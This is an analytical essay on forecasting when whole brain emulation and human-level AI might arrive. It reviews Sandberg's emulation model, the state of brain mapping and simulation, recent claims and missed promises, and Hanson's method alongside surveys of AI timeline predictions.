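The first versions of Sandberg's paper, which Hanson discussed on his blog, used historical price data that the economist William Nordhaus had collected. Version 1.2 used a newer data set and added a second kind of curve, a pure exponential, which never levels off.

| Prices and curve | Median arrival | Middle half of dates | Runs that never get enough hardware | Last technology to arrive |
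|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer data, S-curve (main model) | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Older data, S-curve | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
| Exponential curve | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Usually hardware |

The dates come only from the runs in which emulation arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* omits this condition when it reports a 50% probability by 2064, and also credits the figure to the 2008 roadmap. If the failed runs count as "never", the main model gives emulation a 40% chance by 2064 and 60% by 2080. Sandberg warns against treating the 20% failure rate as a serious estimate, because it only reflects current guesses about brains and computers.

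Leaving out failed runs also makes the two data sets look more alike than they are. Their medians are only five years apart, but only 49% of runs on the older data succeed. The older data therefore gives emulation a chance of only about 25% (0.49 × 0.5) by its median of 2059, and the chance never reaches 50%. Its median is probably earlier partly because its higher failure rate removes many of the runs that would have finished late.

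Changing the curve matters more, since replacing the S-curve with an exponential moves the median by 51 years. The middle half of the dates in the main model covers only 27 years, and it does not overlap with the middle half under the exponential. A forecaster who gave the curves equal weight and ignored failed runs would get a median between 2080 and 2101, in the gap between these ranges. Sandberg writes that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically". This is fair for his conclusion that the probability of emulation could rise from negligible to substantial within a few decades, but hard to accept for the date.

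Hanson objected to the floor that the S-curve puts under computing costs. He agreed that the fall in costs might slow, but found it implausible that it would stop for good while computers remained far more expensive than brains. Biological brains seem far from optimised, so it would be odd if no factory could ever match them. He also complained that a fixed range of budgets implies an economy that has stopped growing.

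He seems right that the floor is a bad reason to conclude that emulation will never come. Sandberg concedes in an appendix that the S-curve is pessimistic here, because a rich enough civilisation might be able to afford vast amounts of computing. But removing the floor makes the forecast later. The exponential follows the average rate of improvement over the whole record, while the S-curve can follow the faster progress after 2000 before it levels off. With the exponential, every run eventually reaches enough hardware, but typically not until the next century.

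Economic growth would close little of this gap. On the roadmap's trend, a budget ten times as large brings the hardware date forward by about six years, and an economy growing at 3% a year takes 78 years to grow tenfold. Spending a much larger share of the economy on emulation would have a bigger effect, but the model doesn't predict such an increase.

Sandberg describes his results as mostly a combination of his own guesses and advises treating them with great caution. The model is useful because it makes those guesses explicit, so critics can replace one and see how the predicted date changes.

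### Which technology arrives last

The last required technology to arrive, the bottleneck, determines both when human brain emulation becomes possible and how much warning comes before it. If computing is the bottleneck, researchers will already be able to scan brains and turn the scans into working models, but they will only be able to afford to run small ones. Emulated animals would then come first, in order of brain size. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse has 0.1% as many synapses (connections between neurons) as a person, a cat 3% and a macaque 14%. With ordinary computers, the mouse would come about 19 years before the human, the cat ten years before and the macaque five. Slower progress in computing would lengthen the warning.

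The neuroscientists whose median dates were 2065 for an emulated mouse and 2125 for an emulated human evidently expect a much longer gap, presumably because they think something besides the price of computers will hold emulation back.

If neuroscience is the bottleneck, there may be no such sequence. Bostrom imagines a project with excellent scans and fast computers whose neuron models are slightly wrong. The simulated brain does nothing useful, like a brain during a severe seizure, until somebody corrects the last mistake and it starts working. Emulated mice might not have given any warning, because the same mistake could have made them fail too. Even close observers could not tell how many mistakes remained or how long they would take to fix. Sandberg adds that the public might by then have stopped following a field that seemed to have made no progress for years.

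More fundamentally, the neuroscience is hard to date because nobody knows what to compare it with. People usually estimate how long a project will take by looking at similar projects. Scanning can reasonably be compared with sequencing the human genome, since both require scaling up a method that works on a small scale. But turning a scan into a running model might need only steady measurement, or it might depend on a discovery that takes two years or sixty. Researchers would have to learn a great deal about the problem to know which, and Sandberg thinks they would find the right comparison too late for it to be useful.

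The same difference appears in the cost estimates of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo. It estimates that one machine would take about 80 years to scan a mouse brain by electron microscopy. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so scanning it would take about 190,000 machine-years, which a project could divide among as many machines as it can afford. The cost of finding the rules by which neurons change as they learn is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many measurements that would require. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The memo therefore leaves open whether scanning or neuroscience will be the bottleneck.

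Money can also speed up some parts more easily than others. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that extra funding would fairly readily buy more microscopes and computers, but better neuroscience is harder to buy.

In the online discussion *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), Katja Grace compared emulation to picking the lock on a store of an advanced civilisation's machines, a point much like Hanson's about the alien broadcast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that people can also learn from a brain bit by bit, and would probably apply useful principles to AI before anyone could copy a whole brain. He still thought a large jump was possible if scanning and computing advanced quickly while neuroscience remained poor.

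How worried one should be about a sudden arrival therefore depends on how often neuroscience is the last technology to be ready. This happens in 35% of successful runs with the newer computer prices and in 51% with the older ones. The two versions differ only in their price histories, which contain no information about neurons.

### Items missing from the list

Sandberg's model includes three technologies and a budget, while the roadmap lists twenty capabilities. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues that most forecasts of emulation cover only a fraction of the technologies it needs, and so can miss a slow one that delays everything else. Sandberg and Bostrom were less concerned because they saw no technology that had to be finished before work on the others could advance, though they allowed that slow progress in one area might slow related areas.

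Leaving out required technologies makes a forecast too early, because the last of twenty technologies to be ready usually arrives later than the last of three. Suppose each technology independently has a 95% chance of being ready by 2070. The chance that all of them are ready is 0.95³, or 86%, for three technologies and 0.95²⁰, or 36%, for twenty. Real technologies are not independent. Better microscopes, for example, help almost every part of neuroscience, so the true figure for twenty would be between 36% and 95%.

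The missing items may include glia, the brain cells that are not neurons, and electricity. The neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet told a workshop in Oxford that the other speakers had neglected glia and that nobody has good models of what they compute (Duettmann and Sandberg (2023), *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*). Sandberg calculated that most of the earliest emulations would need much more power than a living brain, and that a few would need more than the whole world then generated, but he left the cost of that power out of the dates.

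Sandberg's model leaves out the possibility that brains are not computable, because he sees no way to estimate its probability. This would be the most serious omission if minds have some feature that no computer model can reproduce. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and more*, traces much of the optimism about emulation to computationalism, roughly the view that thinking is a kind of computation. He argues that emulation is at best no more compelling than the other distant routes to superintelligence.

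### How many copies on the first day

Computers keep improving while researchers work out the neuroscience, so there may be far more computing power available than the first emulation needs when it runs. This *hardware overshoot* would allow many copies at once, or copies that think much faster than people. Sandberg measures it by how many emulations $1 million could run when the first one arrives, because an emulation begins to compete with a human worker at about that price.

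In the run worked by hand, hardware was the last technology to be ready. The $100 million budget was just enough to pay for one emulation, so $1 million would pay for a hundredth of one. Whenever hardware is the bottleneck, $1 million must pay for between 0.001 and 1 emulations, because budgets range from $1 million to $1 billion.

If the neuroscience took 45 years instead of 22, emulation would arrive in 2074, after 18 more years of falling computing prices. $1 million would then pay to run about eight emulations, or about 79,000 if level 4 also turned out to be detailed enough.

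In the main model, the most typical runs have overshoots below 1,000. But when scanning or neuroscience comes last, the top quarter of overshoots reach several billion and the top tenth reach 10¹⁶, which is more than a million emulations for every person now alive. Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible such cases are.

There is good reason to give very little weight to the most extreme of the fitted price curves. In one run in twenty, the curves give at least 3 × 10⁵² operations per second for a dollar in 2100. Sandberg cites a physical limit of 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a kilogram of computer that stores one bit in every atom. At that limit, a dollar would have to buy at least three billion tonnes of computer. Sandberg chose a curve that levels off because physics must eventually slow the improvement, but some of the fitted curves level off far too late.

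Smaller overshoots are much more believable. The 2026 memo estimates that a human emulation running at up to five times normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. If computing became a thousand times cheaper while neuroscientists were still correcting their models, that would fall to $20 to $80 an hour, and the first successful emulation could compete with professionals immediately. A late breakthrough in neuroscience would therefore give forecasters less warning and have larger effects.

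### Other people's dates

In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) considered whether emulation might arrive by 2063. Their list of requirements adds a simulated body and environment to scanning, translation and computing. They thought the two greatest uncertainties were whether engineers could build tiny probes to record from neurons in a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. They built four scenarios from these uncertainties and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation exists and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

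This forecast may be consistent with Sandberg's model, which gives emulation a slightly less than 40% chance by 2063 when failed runs are included. It sounds more optimistic, but the most likely of four scenarios can have a probability only slightly above 25%. The two forecasts differ on which developments to watch. Eth and colleagues considered the probes highly uncertain, while Sandberg's model doesn't include them separately and defines scanning as scanning a brain once.

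In a more recent estimate based on optimistic assumptions, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, if researchers first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons. He adds that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, to as late as the end of the century. The 2026 memo largely accepts these dates but notes that they seem to be for a generic brain whose connections never change, so it could not learn or form new memories. An emulation of a particular person that could keep learning would presumably take longer.

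Robert McIntyre, whose company Nectome works on preserving brains, told the 2023 workshop that someone might upload a human brain within five years. He thought a scan of every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. The 2026 memo estimates that a one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes, whose components alone would cost $1 billion to $2 billion. Nobody has built close to that many microscopes of the right kind.

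Few others expect emulation so soon. Duettmann and Sandberg wrote that past discussions had generally assumed emulation was a long way off, while dates for human-level AI were broadly uncertain. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) ruled out emulation in the near term because scanning and computing were too limited and large brain-simulation projects had missed their goals. They thought it would probably come in the distant future or after human-level AI, if it came at all. Bostrom's fifteen years end in 2029, and of these forecasters only McIntyre suggested an earlier date.

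## How brain mapping and simulation have progressed against forecasts

Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008, so we now have eighteen years of evidence on how fast the components of brain emulation improve. A 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues collected much of this evidence for five animals. The table shows the state of research on each animal, with results from 2026 added.

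| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | Notable simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About ten complete maps, the first in 1986 | About 50% | Whole nervous system with a body |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Several whole-brain scans, checking unfinished | 70–80% | Mostly single circuits, such as vision to swimming |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete female brain; complete male brain and nerve cord | About 1% | Over 127,000 neurons (2024) |
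| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | 1–2% | 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex (2020) |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Almost none | All 86 billion neurons, with guessed wiring (2024) |

The largest simulation is of the human brain, which is also the one researchers have the least data about. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,012 graphics chips, and needed ten hours to run five minutes of brain time. They estimated the connections from an MRI scan of the lead researcher's head, which is far too coarse to show single cells. The number of neurons in a simulation is therefore a poor guide to progress towards emulation.

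The newest map, of a male fruit fly, took about ten years. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced it in September 2026 as the largest brain map so far. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eye to the neurons that move the legs. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* gives over 166,000 neurons. *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026) gives about 125 million connections, while International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* gives more than 300 million, perhaps because they count different things.

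Recording is further behind. Nobody has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once, which is the threshold Zanichelli and colleagues set for a whole brain. The zebrafish recordings come closest, but they take roughly one picture a second and miss most individual firings. Large totals can also be misleading, because they may combine recordings from many animals. According to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Ανατροπή στη νευροεπιστήμη* (2026), an international group recorded more than 620,000 neurons in 279 regions of the mouse brain by pooling data from 139 mice, which turned a tiny steering wheel for a reward. Each probe picked up only a few hundred neurons at a time. The recordings give a good survey of which regions take part in a decision, but they don't show how the 620,000 neurons would have affected one another in a single brain.

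### A mouse map for $100 million

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that mapping all the neurons of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading, in which people correct places where a computer wrongly split one neuron or joined two, would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the job could take about five years and $100 million.

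His claim rests on three advances. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue in a gel to about twenty times its original size, so ordinary light microscopes can do work that used to require electron microscopes. E11 Bio is developing labels that give each neuron its own combination of proteins, which works like a barcode. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, lets a proofreader get through about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour, 84 times the roughly 800 implied by the Wellcome Trust's estimate.

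Even so, $100 million looks too low for a first map. Dividing the Wellcome Trust's figure for proofreading by 84 gives $83 million to $250 million. Calculated directly, checking a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres at PATHFINDER's rate would take 7.4 million hours and cost $370 million at $50 an hour. Proofreading alone would use most of the budget or exceed it several times over, unless the barcodes work on a whole brain or tracing improves again.

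Schons's more detailed figures, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, are $200 million to $300 million for a first mouse map and $50 million to $75 million for each one after it, so $100 million is closer to the price of a later map. He also mentions a proposal from people behind the barcoding work to make several maps in three years for $150 million. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* cites a longer estimate of 10 to 15 more years.

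The history of mapping costs is encouraging but hard to extrapolate. In today's money, the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron. The cost fell to about $214 for the fruit fly and $100 for larval zebrafish, but it rises to about $1,000 for mice because their neurons are bigger and have many more branches. A person can proofread a fly neuron in half an hour, while a complicated mouse neuron can take 40 hours. To map a mouse brain for $100 million, the cost per neuron would have to fall by a factor of 700, to $1.43.

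Longer neurons also give tracing programs more chances to fail. A neuron that runs for 3 millimetres passes through 100,000 slices if each slice is 30 nanometres thick. If the program makes a mistake at only 0.001% of them, the chance of tracing the whole neuron correctly is

0.99999^100,000 ≈ 37%.

Human neurons can be even longer, and there are over a thousand times as many. Schons estimates that a first human map would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. This is more than he expects the entire first human emulation to cost, so he must be assuming in his budget for the 2040s that mapping will be much cheaper by then.

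### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome records which neurons connect to which. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes it as a table in which the entry A_ij counts the synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The table does not give the exact strength of those synapses, how long a signal takes to cross them, or how readily each neuron fires. Electron microscope images also reveal very little about the molecules in a cell. Two neurons may look alike in them but have different ion channels, and so respond differently to the same input.

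Some of the information needed for brain emulation may be recoverable from dead tissue. A 2021 experiment on mouse cortex found that the size of a synapse predicts its strength. Expansion microscopy lets researchers stain chosen proteins, which would help distinguish cell types, though nobody knows whether that would take ten proteins or several hundred. Hormones and the slower chemical signals that change mood or alertness are harder to recover because they vary from minute to minute.

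For large brains, the most ambitious proposal is to train a program on tissue that researchers have both recorded and mapped, then use it to predict activity in tissue they have only mapped. Schons compares this to speech recognition, which learns from many hours of audio paired with text. One popular transcription program needed 680,000 hours. The best comparable data for a mammal come from the MICrONS project, which spent about $100 million on a single cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and recorded 75,000 neurons for around two hours. If an hour of recording from one mapped cubic millimetre counts as one unit of data, MICrONS collected about two units. Schons does not know whether a working predictor would need 100 units, 1,000 or 10,000, and says the idea might fail altogether.

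### The worm after forty years

Biologists have had a map of the roundworm's nervous system since 1986, so the worm is the obvious test of how useful such a map is. Even that map took longer than its makers expected. The geneticist Gerry Rubin, who arrived as a student in 1971 at the laboratory that made it, recalled that the lab had bought a giant computer to do the tracing. After about two years the researchers realised the computer was nowhere near powerful enough, and they went back to photographic prints and coloured markers.

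By the time researchers finished mapping the worm's wiring, computers were powerful enough to simulate it. According to Schons, one chip from the 1980s could simulate about 2,000 simple neurons, and the worm has 302. Yet specialists still do not accept any emulation of the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project from the 2010s, combined the wiring with models of ion channels and muscles. A newer Chinese model, BAAIWorm, crawls towards simulated chemicals. Both produce only a few behaviours, often inaccurately. Davy Deng, who works on digital brains at MIT, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain.

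The missing information is hard to collect, even from such a small animal. In the best recordings, researchers captured about half the neurons in worms held still and less than a third in worms that could crawl. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and twists its body into shapes that no tracking program can follow.

Better recordings alone would not solve the problem. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together, and neuron C receives 10 units of input each time. A and B might supply 5 units each, or A might supply 9 and B 1. Recordings of this activity can't distinguish the two cases, however long they run. A model fitted to them could therefore have the wrong split, and it would mispredict C's input whenever A fired alone. To measure each neuron's contribution, an experimenter has to silence A or B and record the effect on C. Biologists can do this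 with light in genetically altered worms, and some have proposed doing it systematically for the worm's entire nervous system.

This is good evidence that interpretation, the step from a scan to a working model, is the bottleneck for the worm. It is weaker evidence about how long that step takes, because few people have tried it, and with little money. OpenWorm lists about 125 contributors after a decade, and its former leader, Stephen Larson, has explained that the project depended on other scientists' data and could not decide what they should measure next. A well-funded laboratory that could order its own experiments might have finished years ago, or might have found that a working model requires details nobody had thought to record.

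Progress on the worm also casts doubt on treating emulations of animals with progressively larger brains as warnings that human emulation is approaching. Fly models now seem to be ahead of worm models, although a fly has over 400 times as many neurons. If the price and speed of computing had been the constraint, worm models should have come first by a wide margin.

### A fly brain that tastes sugar

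The fly model that Philip Shiu and his colleagues published in 2024 is probably the best result so far for people who think wiring is most of what matters. They represented each neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Its voltage drifts back to a resting level when nothing happens, rises or falls with each input, and triggers a signal to other neurons when it crosses a threshold. All the neurons had the same threshold, the same rate of leakage and the same delays. The effect of neuron j on neuron i was simply

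w_ij = c × A_ij,

where A_ij is the number of synapses, with a minus sign if they are inhibitory. The researchers chose the constant c by trial and error, and used it for every connection in the brain.

They then switched on the model's sugar-detecting neurons. Activity spread through the network to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts, with firing rates reasonably close to those recorded in real flies. The model also reproduced a known grooming circuit. These results are remarkable for such a crude model, given how much a connectome leaves out.

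There are reasons not to expect the same result from a mouse simulation. Mineault points out that fly brains are wired similarly from one individual to the next, and that wiring determines more of what they do than it does in the mammalian cortex, where learning matters more. Most of the virtual neurons were also inactive, so they could not disturb the feeding response, and the virtual fly had no hunger, no memory and no way to learn. A program guessed from the images whether each synapse was excitatory or inhibitory.

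In a second model published that year, researchers filled in some of the missing values by training. They connected virtual versions of 64 types of neuron the way they are connected in the fly's visual system, then trained the network to detect motion in video clips (Michigan Public, 2024). The trained model predicted how neurons in real flies had responded to the same clips in earlier experiments. This worked because the researchers knew what the circuit was for. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, considers such results promising but says the challenge is to do the same for a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do.

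### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reports that he also claimed 91% behavioural accuracy. The company's video showed a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean itself and then eating.

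Two days later Eon Systems published a much more modest account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is mainly Shiu's 2024 model, and the body and visual system also come from earlier work. A handful of neurons, out of more than a thousand that run from the brain to the body, control turning, speed, grooming and feeding. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into leg movements. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects each movement. They describe the activity in the visual system as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence on what the fly does. They also say outright that the results do not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's behaviour.

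Independent scientists were mostly unimpressed. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, connected a model of the worm's wiring to the same kind of virtual fly body and successfully trained the combination to walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Walking is therefore no evidence that a virtual fly's simulated brain is a fly's, because the trained parts can compensate for almost any network placed between them. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thought that randomly wired neurons might do as well. Shiu, who is now head of engineering at Eon and helped write the 2025 report, conceded that the model was not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin.

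The same thing happened in September, when programmers used the new male fly map to play video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and in most of them the map contributed little to the gameplay. The simulated fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one song and barely used visual input. A convincing test would check that the real wiring behaved like a fly and that a scrambled version with the same number of connections did not.

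### Promises with dates on them

Henry Markram made the best-known promise in this field in July 2009, when he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a detailed model of a human brain within ten years. He was then running the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which had set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. By 2019 nobody had built a detailed model of a human brain. Blue Brain's published models include one of 4.2 million rat neurons, about 2% of the animal's total.

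The Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 with about €1 billion over ten years, adopted much of Markram's aim. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its direction and management, and it later shifted towards building shared tools and databases. It ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain in the detail Markram had promised. The Fudan team's model reached the right number of neurons five years after the deadline in Markram's 2009 forecast, but it has hardly any of the biological detail he had promised.

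Both failed predictions came from people seeking funding, and other neuroscientists doubted the predictions at the time. Forecasters should heavily discount promises like these. The failures are weaker evidence against more cautious estimates, most of which are for dates that have not yet passed.

| Made in | Promise or forecast | Due | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Markram: detailed human brain model | 2019 | Missed |
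| 2013 | Human Brain Project: whole human brain simulation | 2023 | Missed |
| 2023 | US National Institutes of Health: scan of a thirtieth of a mouse brain | 2028 | Open |
| 2025 | Schons: faithful emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, given $100 million | 2028–2033 | Open |
| 2026 | Zebrafish team: finished map of the fish they had recorded | 2026 | Still in progress in early September |
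| 2026 | Eon Systems: emulated mouse brain | 2028 | Open |

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. The plan looks very unlikely to succeed by a demanding standard, because Eon would need a mouse connectome, and the most optimistic estimates for that alone are three to five years from the start of a funded project. Eon could still release a simulation with 70 million neurons and guessed connections, and call it an emulation.

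### Which components kept to schedule

Computing has been fairly predictable, but it has fallen short of the faster of the two trends in the 2008 roadmap. Under that trend, $1 million would have bought 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2019, enough for a simple model of a human brain. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and costs perhaps $25,000, so the chips for 10¹⁸ still cost about $25 million. If prices fall tenfold every 6.36 years, as in the roadmap's slower trend, they would cost $1 million around 2035, a little before the 2042 date the roadmap gave for that trend.

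However, forecasts based on operations per dollar left out memory and communication between chips, which turned out to be tighter constraints. The chips in the Fudan simulation spent most of their time waiting for data from one another. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a single modern chip could do the arithmetic for a simple model of a mouse brain, but the model needs one or two thousand gigabytes of memory and the chip has only 288.

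Mapping has moved in the expected direction, from worms to flies and then to pieces of mouse brain, but its cost and computing time have been hard to predict. Within about two years, the Wellcome Trust's cost estimate for proofreading was too high by a factor of 84. In 2022, processing the images of a mouse brain would have taken 1,000 graphics chips 226 years, and Schons now estimates one or two years. These reductions came from better tracing programs and faster graphics chips, so a forecaster who tracked only improvements in microscopes would have missed them.

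Recording has the smoothest trend. Since 2008, the number of single-neuron readings that researchers can take from a living brain each second has risen about a hundredfold, to about 20 million with the best methods. Recording a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion readings a second, and a whole human brain 17 trillion. If the trend continued, whole-mouse recording would arrive around 2049 and whole-human recording around 2075. It may well not continue, because light does not reach deep into a large brain, electrodes damage tissue, and researchers cannot alter a person's genes to make the neurons glow. These dates are better read as the earliest possible, which is why emulation depends so much on predicting neural activity from brain structure.

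There is no trend to extrapolate for interpretation. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing simulations from 0 to 3 on ten qualities, and none did well on all ten, but the scores do not measure how far the simulations are from success. Jeffrey Brown, who works on brain mapping at MIT, says that scientists do not agree on what would be good enough. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the Eon episode by calling for agreed definitions and tests. Without them, even the neuroscientists' median date of 2045 for an emulated worm will be difficult to score, because some researchers could announce success while others denied that the worm had been emulated.

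## Dating human-level software

To date human-level software, a forecaster has to extrapolate some measure of AI ability and decide what value of it would amount to human level. Several such measures have risen steadily for years, and forecasters have a fair record at extrapolation. But nobody knows what value of any measure would amount to human level, and forecasters have no record of choosing one, because human-level software has not arrived. Brain emulation, by contrast, has a fairly clear goal, but nobody has a trend to extrapolate for its hardest part, turning a scan into a working model.

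### Two to four centuries

Hanson's own method uses researchers' judgment instead of measurements. In August 2012, after a conference on probability in AI, he estimated in *AI Progress Estimate* that the areas of the field he knew best had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with similar experience roughly agreed.

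Hanson kept asking specialists until 2017. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. Two experts on constraint satisfaction, which covers problems such as timetabling, said that programs had already matched people at it twenty years earlier. Hanson wanted answers about each field as people had defined it two decades before, because specialists could otherwise redefine their field around whatever had gone well.

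If a field covers a share *p* of the distance in twenty years and continues at the same pace, the time remaining is

20 ÷ *p* − 20 years,

which is 380 years for 5% and 180 years for 10%. Hanson later rounded this to two to four centuries for half of the subfields to reach human level. He expected a broadly capable machine to take longer still, because it would need human ability in most of them.

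Human-level software could arrive early even if the average wait is long. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that if human-level AI depended on a single discovery that could come at any time, an average wait of two centuries would mean a 0.5% chance every year. That is about 5% over a decade. If progress comes in many small steps and most of them remain, the chance over the next decade is much lower.

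Hanson knew that researchers give far earlier dates when asked directly. Grace (2015) described the same mismatch in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* People expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, but their accounts of past progress implied centuries. Hanson trusts the accounts of past progress. He thinks people overlook messy details when they consider AI in general, whereas someone who has spent twenty years on one problem remembers every remaining obstacle. He also pointed out that researchers' direct answers are inconsistent, since they put the date when most people lose their jobs roughly twice as far away as the date when machines can do nearly everything.

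His sample was about fifteen people he happened to meet. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied his arithmetic to a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers as well, and got very different dates.

| Who answered | Median years to human level, from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's contacts (about 15) | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield (8) | 142 | 2162 |
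| 2016 survey, at least 10 years (38) | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years (69) | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, everyone (107) | 36 | 2056 |

Newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, but acceleration would also make their reports imply earlier dates than veterans' reports do. Suppose a field covers 2% of the distance to human level in fifteen years and another 8% in the next five. A veteran of all twenty years reports 10%, which implies 180 more years at that rate. Someone who arrived for the last five saw the field cover 8 of the remaining 98 percentage points, which implies 56 more years. Both reports are accurate, but they cover different periods. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was speeding up.

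### Why the centuries don't follow

The extrapolation assumes that each percentage point takes as long as the last. This can be badly wrong, as it would be for savings that earn compound interest. Someone who starts with $1,000 and earns 10% a year needs about 48 years to reach $100,000, a tenth of the way to $1 million. By Hanson's arithmetic, she would need another 435 years to reach $1 million, but she would actually need 24.

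Like the savings account, the computing power behind AI research has grown exponentially. If it rose a thousandfold during the twenty years the experts were judging, 372 years of growth "at current rates" would multiply it by about 10⁵⁶. Conventional computers doing that much work would need far more energy than all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth. Critics of the method conclude that the last 90% of the distance will probably take much less than nine times as long as the first 10%.

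Assuming a constant rate of progress also caused problems in particular fields. In 2016 Henry Kautz told Hanson that language processing had come 10% of the way to human level in twenty years, which implies reaching it around 2196. Kautz added that he had seen noticeable acceleration in the last five years, which the formula doesn't account for. This turned out to be the useful part of his answer, as language models were writing essays and working programs within a decade.

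Hanson's method treats translation, question answering and image recognition separately, but developers of large neural networks have improved all three with one general method of training. The 2016 answers already looked odd on this point, because machine learning as a whole should not reach human level before its subfields do. Yet the median implied wait was 32 more years among people who described the whole field and 44 among those who described narrow subfields.

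Hanson acknowledged in the 2019 interview that past experience is a guide only while the problems, tools and incentives remain similar. At the time, he saw no sign that the AI boom was different from earlier ones. Human-level software could still be a long way off, but the experts' answers gave little reason to expect it to take centuries.

### Ninety-five published dates

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) examined the direct guesses that Hanson distrusted. They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone had given a range. The predicted dates were commonly fifty years apart.

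Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about when people predict AI will arrive. The first is that people predict it will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected this theory because, of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the end of that lifespan. The second is that people always predict AI is about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They called this weak evidence that people habitually place AI about twenty years away, which seems right, since nobody knows how the dates would be spread without such a habit.

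Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column they had apparently used recorded the basis of each prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

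The groups did differ when Armstrong sorted the predictors properly. Among researchers working specifically on general AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. AI Impacts (2015) cleaned the data and found median dates of 2033 and 2051 for these two groups, counting only predictions made since 2000. The difference may be mostly due to self-selection, because someone who thinks general AI is near has more reason to work on it. People with surprising views are also more likely to publish them, which would explain why surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people.

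So experts' predictions differ from non-experts', but the data can't show whether they are more accurate. Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical case for doubting the experts still holds despite the error. People predict well when they face similar problems repeatedly, can break them into parts and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone guessing the date of the first human-level machine has none of these advantages, unless she also makes shorter-term predictions that could prove wrong.

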